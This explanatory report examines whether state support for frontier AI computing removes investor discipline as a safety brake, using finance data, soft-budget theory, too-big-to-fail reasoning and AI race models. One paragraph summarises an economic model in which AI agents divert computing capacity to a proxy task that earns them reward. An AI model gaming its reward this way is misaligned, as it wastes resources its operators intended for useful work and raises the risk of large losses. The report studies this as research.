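# State-Backed AI Computing and the Loss of Market Discipline as a Safety Brake

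## What frontier AI costs, who pays, and how a lack of profit could slow it

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models spend enormous sums on computing power, and some spend far more than they earn. Private investors have so far covered most of the gap. Governments now help too, with loans, tax relief, cheap land and electricity, and purchases of shares. This support puts taxpayers' money at risk, and it may also make AI less safe. Investors who tire of losses can slow a technology by refusing to fund it, and a government that funds it in their place removes that check. People disagree about whether this check is real and whether it would make AI any safer.

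### Compute, and why each generation needs more of it

*Compute* means the computing power, mainly specialized chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI models. A model like those behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, the chips process vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. A model with more numbers can capture more, but it needs more arithmetic for each pass over the data and more data to make use of its size. The finished model also uses compute each time someone asks it a question.

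Models have improved in a fairly regular way as developers enlarged them, but with diminishing returns: each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A developer that wants a clearly better model must therefore plan for a much bigger bill. This way of making progress is *frontier scaling*, and a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest level of capability is a *frontier developer*. Cheaper chips and better algorithms hold the bill down somewhat. Even so, *The prospect of an AI winter*, an essay on an online forum of the effective altruism movement, gives "an increased willingness to spend" as perhaps the most important reason why developers can train ever larger models. (An AI winter is a period in which money and interest drain out of the field.)

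AI's dependence on spending makes it unusually sensitive to its investors. In a discussion under a newsletter post by the writer Benjamin Todd, one participant contrasted AI with the iPhone. A frontier developer can always use more money, whereas Apple in 2017 held more than $250 billion in cash and had no good way to invest it, so a burst bubble would probably have harmed the iPhone's technology less.

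### Who pays

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer whose revenue does not cover its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). That implies costs of about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Between the second quarter and the third, the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, but the total loss grew by $800 million.

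The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) notes that the loss figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion, and that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. The figure also does not separate the cost of serving current users from the cost of training the next model, and only the training is frontier scaling.

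Not all frontier developers have heavy losses, either. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the same quarter and an operating loss of only $567 million, and it made a 15% margin on its own adjusted measure. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so their revenues are not exactly comparable, but the gap in their losses is far too wide for this difference to explain.

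*Hyperscalers*, the few companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale, can fund AI with profits from their older businesses in advertising, software, retail and cloud services. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, buildings and power supply. OpenAI's loss for the quarter was about a twentieth of that sum.

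Even these companies are now under financial strain. The table sets their spending plans beside their free cash flow, the cash left from ordinary business after capital expenditure. The cash flow figures come from a Chinese-language report, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), which warns that the companies do not all calculate free cash flow the same way.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
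|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | –$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | –$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |

A profitable business can have negative free cash flow. Amazon's cloud division earned an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, and Google's earned about $11.1 billion. The companies are paying now for equipment that they expect to earn money from for years. But 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects six hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

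The easiest source for the rest of the money is a company's own profits, since no outsider has to approve the spending. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* reports that the largest technology companies covered most of their capital spending from profits through 2024. Young developers such as OpenAI have no such profits, so they sell shares to investors, who lose their stake if the company fails.

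Debt has become much more important. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expected the size of the planned investment to push companies from cash to borrowing, with a fast-growing role for private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. Some of this borrowing is hard to see. A hyperscaler signs a contract to rent a data center that another company will own, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the lease goes onto the hyperscaler's books only when the building comes into use. Meta kept the full debt for its $27 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana off its balance sheet by using a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital held 80%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reported that the European Central Bank (ECB)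 estimated such off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion across eight companies.

Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, also provide funding by investing in the companies that buy their chips or financing the purchases, so part of the demand for chips depends on the sellers' own money. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that this circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". That leaves investors as a less reliable check, because they can only react to losses they can see.

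### How a lack of profit could act as a brake

*Market discipline* is the pressure that investors, lenders and customers put on a firm by withholding money when they expect losses. The legal scholar Cheryl Block (1992), in *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, described its effect on managers and investors. Managers whose jobs and salaries depend on the firm's survival avoid excessive risks. Investors ask for a higher return as the risk grows, and stay away when no return on offer is high enough.

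Nothing in this mechanism concerns safety. An investor who expects a poor return will abandon a careful developer as readily as a reckless one. Still, anything that slows frontier scaling before its risks are under control works as a *safety brake*, whether or not anybody meant it to, and a shortage of willing investors could do so by accident. The argument that state support removes such a brake consists of four claims:

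1. Frontier scaling loses money.
2. Investors would therefore cut it back.
3. A cutback would make AI safer.
4. State support prevents the cutback.

Hardly anyone makes all four parts of the argument together. It is mostly implicit in the debate over whether AI is a financial bubble, where writers take up one or two parts, often with concerns other than safety.

The losses get the most attention. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites an analysis which found that hyperscalers have spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than AI has brought in. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) draws the usual conclusion that without profits "investors are going to start asking some hard questions". *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) goes further and welcomes the sharp fall in AI stocks in November 2026 as a dose of "discipline". But Croucher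 was writing about finance, and he expected the technology to thrive rather than slow down, even if many of the companies paying for it did not thrive.

Others doubt that investors would cut back far. One reply under Todd's post agrees that a lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but adds that share prices can crash without investment falling much. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, is confident that the core investments in AI progress would survive a panic. The hyperscalers' profits may be the reason. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a 2024 forum post, describes their main businesses as "cash cows" that let chief executives keep funding AI for as long as shareholders with a majority of the votes believe in its growth. Shareholders who stop believing can sell, but the sale takes no cash out of the company. On this view, market discipline is a strong constraint on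 OpenAI but a weak one on Google. The constraint on hyperscalers would tighten as they borrow more, since lenders can refuse to renew a loan.

The link to safety appears mainly among people who worry about very powerful AI. The forum essay *What happens if we have another AI winter* reports the view that a winter would help because it "would buy us more time to prepare", but raises two objections. First, OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems roughly as capable as people across the board, and a shortage of funds might only delay it from 2030 to 2040. Second, people who had warned of rapid progress might lose their credibility and so waste the extra time, a fear Leicht shares. The first objection is weaker than the second, because ten years is a long time to work on an unsolved technical problem.

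*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, a US group critical of corporate power, opposes rescues. It argues that bailouts encourage excessive risk-taking and so lead to worse financial crises. Matthew Scherer, who wrote the report, sees no evidence that AI far beyond human ability is attainable, so he has no reason to value a pause for safety's sake.

State support removes a safety brake only if three conditions hold. Frontier scaling must be unprofitable, because otherwise a lack of profit would not slow it. A cutback must improve safety, because otherwise state support may waste public money without making AI more dangerous. And the support must pay for something that private investors would have refused to fund, which is a hard condition to meet when four companies alone plan to spend more than $700 billion in a year.

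### What governments can give, and who bears the loss

A government can shift the risk of an AI investment in several ways, which differ in who pays if the investment fails.

| Form of support | What the government does | Who bears the loss if the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Pays part of the cost and asks for nothing back | Taxpayers |
| Equity | Buys shares, sometimes through a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a state owns) | Taxpayers, alongside private shareholders; they also share any gain |
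| Loans | Lends, often on easier terms than private lenders offer | Taxpayers, for whatever the borrower cannot repay |
| Guarantees, or backstops | Promises to repay private lenders if the borrower cannot | Taxpayers, in place of the lenders |
| Tax relief | Forgoes revenue through credits or faster deductions | Other taxpayers, who may have paid even if the project succeeds |
| Guaranteed purchases | Commits itself to buy compute or AI services | The public budget, which may pay for capacity it does not need |
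| Land and power | Provides sites, grid connections or electricity cheaply | Public landowners and utilities, and other electricity customers through their bills |
| Relaxed rules | Waives or delays legal requirements | People exposed to the harm that the rules would have prevented |

These forms weaken market discipline to different degrees. When a government buys shares beside private investors, those investors still lose money if the company fails, so they still have reason to be careful. A guarantee removes the lender's reason to be careful. The Open Markets Institute recounts that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025 and retreated after a public outcry.

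Later writers on AI have borrowed Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. She defines a bailout as government help meant to keep financially distressed enterprises from failing. An *overt* bailout is explicit and usually takes the form of direct aid, a loan or a loan guarantee. A *covert* bailout helps a troubled firm through special tax breaks, relief from regulation, or tariffs and quotas that keep foreign competitors out.

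The carmaker Chrysler received both an overt and an indirect bailout. In 1979 Congress authorized guarantees for up to $1.5 billion of its debt, provided that banks, employees, suppliers, and state and local governments contributed at least $1.43 billion in aid and concessions. Chrysler repaid the guaranteed loans early, and the government made $311 million on rights to buy its shares. In 1981 a change in tax law let loss-making companies sell their equipment on paper to profitable ones, which could use the tax deductions, and lease it back at a lower rent. Chrysler reported gains of $68.3 million from such deals between 1981 and 1983. Far fewer people would have recognized these deals as a rescue. In a later article, *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block predicted that indirect bailouts would probably continue even if Congress ended overt ones.

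Much of the present support for AI is not a bailout by her definition. She counts a firm as failing when it is unlikely to meet its financial obligations in the near future, and a developer with large losses and willing investors does not fit that description. She calls help to such a firm an incentive subsidy, which encourages an activity the government favors, and she grants that a society may want to take some risk off investors for the sake of innovation. The difference matters for market discipline because a subsidy lowers a project's cost now, while the prospect of a bailout makes investors less afraid of future losses. That prospect invites *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists say an organization that expects such a rescue has a *soft budget constraint*.

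Relaxing rules can also affect safety, even when no money is transferred. In 1981 Congress gave only the steel industry more time to meet clean-air standards, because the industry was in distress. An AI industry in similar trouble could ask for exemptions from testing or liability rules. Granting them would directly reduce safety, even if investors still cut their spending.

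## How an expected rescue changes what gets funded

The idea of the soft budget constraint comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who used it from 1976 on to explain how state-owned firms in socialist countries could lose money year after year and keep operating. An ordinary shop has a hard constraint because it must eventually cover its spending from its earnings. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, wrote that the constraint softens when another institution, typically the state, pays for whatever the firm spends beyond its earnings. Subsidies, tax exemptions and easy credit can all soften it. The firm then responds less to prices and works less efficiently, and it may try to buy more than is available.

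Kornai defined a budget as softer when there is a higher "subjective probability" that outside help will cover excess spending. Kornai (2014) later argued in *The Soft Budget Constraint* that the problem develops only when people come to count on rescue, not from single bailouts alone. By this test, the Chrysler guarantees of 1979 softened budgets only to the extent that other companies began to expect similar treatment.

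*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares the problem with other commitment problems, in which someone would gain by committing to a promise in advance but will want to break it when the time comes. A government's promise never to rescue an industry is one example. It makes investors careful now but becomes very hard to keep if the industry collapses.

### A guarantee on a losing bet

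Suppose a training run costs $10 billion and has a 30% chance of producing a model that earns $25 billion. Otherwise, it earns nothing. The expected return, meaning the average over many such bets, is 30% of $25 billion, or $7.5 billion. That is less than the cost, so investors refuse to fund it.

The government now promises to cover 60% of any loss, so investors get $6 billion back if the run fails. Failure has a 70% chance, so the promise adds $4.2 billion to their expected return. This brings the total to $11.7 billion, and they fund the run.

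| Gain or loss, in billions of dollars | Success (30%) | Failure (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors without the guarantee | +15 | –10 | –2.5 |
| Investors with the guarantee | +15 | –4 | +1.7 |
| Taxpayers with the guarantee | 0 | –6 | –4.2 |

With the guarantee, investors and taxpayers together lose $2.5 billion on average, the same amount investors would have lost without it.

Investors do not need a formal promise. If they think there is a 60% chance that the government would cover 60% of the loss, that belief is worth 60% of $4.2 billion, or about $2.5 billion, which is just enough to close the gap. If the run then fails and the government refuses to pay, taxpayers lose nothing, but the developer has still spent the $10 billion. It may also have a very capable model, since a model can fail commercially without failing technically. A rescue that nobody had expected would cost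 taxpayers money without having influenced the decision to train. Investors' beliefs before a run therefore matter more for frontier scaling than the government's actions after it.

At a 20% chance of the same rescue, the expected return would reach only about $8.3 billion, and investors would still refuse. A rescue that unlikely changes the decision only for projects that were already close to breaking even.

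Guarantees also change which projects people choose. Krugman (1998), in *What Happened to Asia?*, imagined the owner of a finance company who has raised $100 million from lenders with a government guarantee, has put in no money of his own, and can walk away if the company goes bankrupt. A safe investment would return $107 million. A risky one would return either $120 million or $80 million with equal probability, an average of $100 million. The owner would earn $7 million from the safe investment. He would earn $20 million from the risky one half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $10 million, because someone else would bear the losses. He would therefore choose the risky investment, even though its average return to society is $7 million lower.

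Owners with guaranteed loans care only about the best case. Krugman called what an asset would be worth if everything went well its "Pangloss value", after Voltaire's incurable optimist. Land that will bring in $100 in rent with a probability of one third, and $25 otherwise, is worth $50 on average, but these owners will bid against each other until the price reaches $100. Because the supply of land is fixed, the guarantee doubles its price without producing any more of it. Advanced chips and electricity are also scarce in the short run, so some of the money that a guarantee drew into AI would probably go to chipmakers and power companies through higher prices instead of paying for larger models.

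Krugman meant this to explain the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Corbett, Irwin and Vines report that he later "conceded defeat" in the debate over whether the economies' worsening underlying condition or a panic had caused the crisis. The arithmetic still holds, but only for owners with nothing of their own at stake. Shareholders in an AI developer can lose what they paid for their shares, so they should be more careful than Krugman's owner.

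### Why a funder keeps paying

*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why borrowers often have no reason to believe a government's promise to withdraw its money if a project goes badly.

Suppose that a state bank has already spent $10 billion on a developer's new model, and the work has fallen far behind. Another $4 billion would finish it, and the finished model would earn $6 billion. The whole project costs $14 billion and returns $6 billion, so nobody would have approved it at the outset. But because the bank cannot recover the first $10 billion, it loses $10 billion if it stops and $8 billion if it finishes, so finishing is now the rational choice.

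The greater damage comes earlier, when developers decide whether to apply for money. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, good projects need one round of funding and poor ones need two. Developers know which kind they have, but the lender finds out only after the first round. The developer of a poor project would rather not start than lose funding halfway, but gains reputation, skills or perks if the project is completed. A believable threat to stop funding after the first round would therefore deter these developers. But the lender will want to finish a project once it has started, so the threat is not believable. Developers of poor projects apply along with those of good ones, and the lender, who cannot tell the projects apart, funds both kinds.

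Spreading the lending over many small lenders can make the threat to cut off funding credible. The first lender has no money left for another round and must bring in a new lender. Supervision raises the value of the finished project, but the new lender cannot see how much the first lender has supervised, and wants a share of the return. The first lender would then keep only part of the benefit of supervising, so it supervises less, and the project is worth less. If this cut the finished model's value from $6 billion to $3 billion, nobody would lend the last $4 billion needed to finish it. Developers with poor projects foresee this and never apply.

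In the model's notation, each round of funding costs 1. The value of finishing a poor project, net of the cost of supervision, is Π\* with one large lender and Π\*\* with two small ones, and Π\*\* is always the lower. Small lenders keep out poor projects that a large lender would let in only when

Π\* > 1 > Π\*\*

If both values are below 1, even a state bank won't pay to finish a poor project. If both are above 1, private lenders will pay to finish it too, so spreading the loans across lenders doesn't impose discipline. A nearly complete data center probably falls into the second group, because a little more money makes it useful to some tenant.

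Governments find it especially hard to stop funding a failing project. Dewatripont and Maskin observe that a state can always find more money, if necessary by printing it. A lender that counts the developer's benefits as well as its own profit, as a government might, is also more willing to pay to finish a project. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, adds that officials who supervise a failing state firm would have to admit their failure if they sold it, so they keep it afloat and gamble on its recovery.

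But a developer can have a soft budget without government support. When Google funds its own AI laboratory out of its profits, it resembles the single large lender far more than a crowd of small ones, so the theory predicts that the laboratory's budget will be somewhat soft. State support should make the biggest difference to developers such as OpenAI, which have to keep persuading outsiders to fund them.

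Hard discipline also discourages some good projects. Dewatripont and Maskin add a type of project that is slow but very profitable, and that looks the same as a poor one at the halfway point. Small lenders would cut off both, so capable developers choose quick projects with modest returns. Large lenders can fund the slow, profitable projects, but they also end up funding some poor ones. If enough developers are capable and the slow projects pay enough, large lenders leave everyone better off. Defenders of AI spending could argue that frontier scaling is such a project, and an investor could not disprove this at the halfway point.

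### Too big to fail

A company is *too big to fail* when its collapse would hurt so many others that people expect the government to save it, whatever the government has said. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that no government can credibly rule out such rescues, which makes governments society's insurers of last resort.

Lenders charge less interest when they expect a government rescue. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of defaulting within a year and leaving its lenders nothing, and safe loans pay 4%. A lender then needs about 15.6% interest to do as well on average as with a safe loan. If the lender thinks there is an 80% chance that the government would repay the whole debt, the chance of a loss falls to 2%, and about 6.1% interest is enough. The company saves more than nine percentage points even though no law or contract guarantees its debt. The reverse happened to large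 US banks after the 2008 financial crisis, when investors came to expect fewer bailouts. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) estimates that the banks' wholesale borrowing costs rose by roughly 170%, after allowing for their risk of insolvency.

AI has grown large enough to make the expectation of a government rescue plausible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since ChatGPT's launch. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht argues that OpenAI gains more from the impression that the government would rescue it than from an actual rescue, because investors might never trust it again after one. The impression reassures lenders and partners, and it gives the company leverage with politicians, who must fear a stock market crash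 if they withdraw their support. Leicht thinks Friar's remark about a backstop hurt OpenAI because the impression works best when nobody mentions it.

Leicht doubts that there would be a bailout. Governments rescue companies to save jobs, as with the US carmakers in 2008 and 2009, or for their strategic value, as with the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, and a crash would cast doubt on the strategic value of AI. New owners could also reuse data centers and chips much more easily than they could convert a car factory, and both AI and bailouts are unpopular. These are good reasons for lenders to put the probability of rescue well below 80%. But they apply better to a single company than to a whole industry, and Leicht finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive if OpenAI failed.

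### From waste to danger

Both of the invented AI projects are bad bets by design. A real training run may benefit people who never pay the developer, for instance by speeding up medical research or producing methods that others copy. The $10 billion run loses $2.5 billion on average. If it brought outsiders more than that in benefits, society would gain from it, and the guarantee would correct underinvestment instead of causing waste. For this sort of reason, Leicht supports governments sharing some of the risks of AI as a whole, as long as they do not take on the risks of one company's business strategy.

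Harm to outsiders counts against the guarantee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so a developer's costs understate the cost to society. The guarantee in the example is worthwhile only if the benefits to outsiders exceed the harms to them by more than $2.5 billion, and the theory of soft budgets can't be used to estimate either the benefits or the harms. The theory explains why loss-making projects get funded, but such projects aren't necessarily dangerous. A shoe factory that the state keeps open, for example, wastes leather and labor without putting anyone in much danger. A conclusion about safety also depends on two further claims, that the extra money pays for more capable models and that people do not yet know how to control them.

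*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses an economic model to link the amount of AI to its risk. AI agents in the model can divert computing capacity from useful work to a proxy task that earns them a reward, and the more they divert, the higher the probability of a large loss. After such a loss, households have less to invest, and in one calculation AI capacity falls by 20% in the next period. Useful AI services become scarcer, which gives the agents a stronger reason to do useful work, and the probability of a loss drops from 4.88% to 2.97%. By the same logic, a government that replaced the lost capacity would cancel this reduction in risk. But the effect comes from changes in the agents' rewards rather than growth in their capabilities, and the paper doesn't settle whether private investment in AI is too high.

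Moral hazard could make AI more dangerous even if it led to no extra training. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $10 billion, and a $500 million precaution would lower the probability of the accident by ten percentage points. The precaution saves $1 billion on average, so a developer that bears the whole loss will pay for it. If the government would cover 60% of the loss, the precaution saves the developer only $400 million on average, so the developer skips it.

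*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) discusses a related problem, *charity hazard*, in which people take too little care because they expect relief after a disaster. This would affect frontier AI only if a disaster were large enough to force an emergency response and the government regarded the industry as critical to the economy or national security. The relief could take the form of emergency services rather than a bailout. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services, even if they ultimately repaid the money. An AI disaster might instead turn the public against the industry and bring strict regulation, and a developer that feared this would have good reason to be careful.

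Customers can also give a developer reason to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that buy access to an AI model and bear costs related to its safety. They pay more for a safer model, so the developer earns back some of its safety spending, and competition among the buyers generally raises that spending. A developer that can count on public money has less need to please such buyers. Yet the paper finds that subsidies raise safety investment, at the public's expense. Audits and fines raise it too and need no extra funds, but they reduce the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption.

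## How subsidies change a race between rivals

A developer willing to spend another six months on safety tests may skip them if a rival is about to finish. *Race models* describe this pressure mathematically, with rivals choosing how much safety to give up in order to finish first. State money could make a race more dangerous even if every developer in it would have found private funding anyway, because the money can speed up one rival, bring in another, or make winning matter more.

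### The basic model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, and any value between 0 and μ is equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with s = 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time, whatever precautions the losers took.

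A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters relative to corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but often does if they range from 0 to 1.

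Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

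If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's level, s. Its payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s for staying behind. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is therefore the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

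| What the teams know | Safety level (never above 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capability, not even their own | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Only their own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

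Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster.

| Race | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a higher μ reduce the danger in all three cases. Extra teams usually increase it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether knowing only their own capability is more dangerous than knowing everybody's depends on the enmity and μ.

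### What state money does to each quantity

Armstrong and colleagues did not study subsidies, so any conclusion about state money is an inference from their formulas. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses their model, interprets capability (c) as a firm's speed of development given its "talent, money, and other resources". Under that interpretation, a subsidy increases c.

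Suppose that everyone knows the capabilities, enmity is 1, the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the follower 0.3. The gap is 0.6, so the probability of disaster is 40%. If a government subsidy raises the follower to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the probability doubles to 80%, although the follower still loses. If the subsidy instead raises the leader to 1.1, the gap grows to 0.8 and the probability falls to 20%. Raising both by the same amount leaves the probability unchanged. Unfortunately, the government whose companies trail has the most obvious reason to subsidize.

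A new entrant adds danger only if it can compete closely with the leader. When all capabilities are known, a fifth-place developer that public money keeps in business has no effect on the leader's choice about safety. In the formula, risk rises with the number of teams because a larger field is more likely to contain a close second. A government can also reduce the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. A joint public project could do this and also lower enmity between teams.

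With a gap of 0.4, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.8 to 0.4. National rivalry could plausibly cause such an increase. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times the rival's capability, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure even if nobody attacks it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments that see AI as an arms race delay or dilute concrete rules while professing support for responsible AI. But rivalry may cause the subsidies rather than result from them, in which case ending the subsidies would not reduce enmity.

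Governments have the least influence over μ, which Armstrong and colleagues consider largely a matter of technology. They suggest directing research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, and public research money could help with that.

### When both governments subsidize

The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer explained in 1985 why governments get drawn into subsidy contests. In their model, two companies from different countries sell the same product in a third country, and each decides how much to produce.

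Suppose the first unit would sell for about $12 more than it costs to make, and every further unit lowers the price by $1. Without subsidies, each country's company sells four units at $4 above cost and earns $16. If country A pays its company $3 per unit, that company sells six units and its rival sells three, at $3 above cost. Company A earns $36, including an $18 subsidy, so country A nets $18 and country B gets $9. If both countries pay the subsidy, each company sells five units at $2 above cost and earns $25, of which $15 is taxpayers' money.

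| Net gain, in dollars | B does not subsidize | B subsidizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not subsidize** | A 16, B 16 | A 9, B 18 |
| **A subsidizes** | A 18, B 9 | A 10, B 10 |

Country A does better with a subsidy whether or not B has one, and the same is true of B. Both therefore subsidize, and each gets $10 instead of $16. Their companies each earn $25 instead of $16, so they have a reason to lobby for the subsidies to continue. If the countries could choose any rate, they would settle on $2.40 per unit and get $11.52 each, which is still less than the $16 they would get without subsidies.

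Customers gain too, since they get ten units instead of eight at a lower price. In most industries, this benefit partly makes up for the subsidies. With frontier AI, the extra output might be larger training runs, and if nobody knows how to control the resulting models, that output could be the main harm.

Spencer and Brander, in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, extended the argument to research subsidies, which are closer to the AI case, and again found that the countries would jointly do better without the contest. A subsidy works in these models because the government acts first, which convinces the rival company that the subsidized one will expand. But the result depends on how companies compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if companies compete on price instead of quantity, the best policy can be an export tax. AI developers compete on both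 price and the scale of their models, so the table gives a reason to expect subsidy contests but does not prove that governments are in one.

### Cheaper compute

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models an AI race in which compute has a price, so subsidies can affect the race. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The results depend on three parameters: β is how strongly performance grows with the compute used for it, α is how strongly safety grows with the compute used for it, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Better performance gives a developer a better chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone.

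If the developers are alike, cheaper compute makes AI less safe only when θ is greater than α/β. Developers respond to a lower price by buying more compute for both purposes. If both amounts grow by a factor k, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of k to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, each developer doubles its compute, and the odds start at one to one, a 50% chance. With θ = 1.5 the chance of avoiding disaster falls to about 46%, and with θ = 0.5 it rises to about 54%. Subsidies for everyone can therefore make AI safer or more dangerous depending on θ, which nobody has measured for the most capable systems. Jensen and colleagues mention evidence that language models become harmless at about the same rate as they become helpful as they get larger, but a chatbot's good behavior is weak evidence about how hard a much more capable system would be to control.

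They also tried halving the price of compute for only one developer. When θ is high, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping the weaker one, as in the example with the gap between leader and follower, but helping neither is safer still. When θ is low, it can be better to help the weaker developer, because a stronger leader would push the weaker one to cut corners. This reverses the result for catch-up subsidies.

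An enormous subsidy for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely at any value of θ, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap compute for safety. But unless θ is low, safety gets worse before it gets better as the subsidy grows, so a moderate subsidy may do more harm than a small or an enormous one. Subsidizing the more careful developer can also backfire if it is only slightly more careful than its rival, because the rival takes more risks to keep up.

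Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many sets of parameter values but did not prove them. Developers in their model also cannot enter or leave the race. This excludes the case most relevant to market discipline, in which a developer would have to drop out without state support.

### Rivals, prizes and patience

The number of rivals plays a larger role in race models from 2026. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. With only a few firms, it also lowers the probability of a disaster once the AI arrives, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above a critical number of firms, it raises that probability. Firms in such a crowded race keep going even when they expect powerful AI to do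 them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. A lack of expected profit would not stop these firms, though it might stop investors from funding them.

The same paper suggests that a public project that puts safety before speed could lead private competitors to be more careful (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Dziuda recommends both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Public money that creates more developers would go against that recommendation.

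Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how fast labs would move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between research, safety and customers. In the main scenario, three labs devote half of their compute to research and complete the transition in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The probability is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. A common rule limiting research at all three labs would lengthen the transition to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6%.

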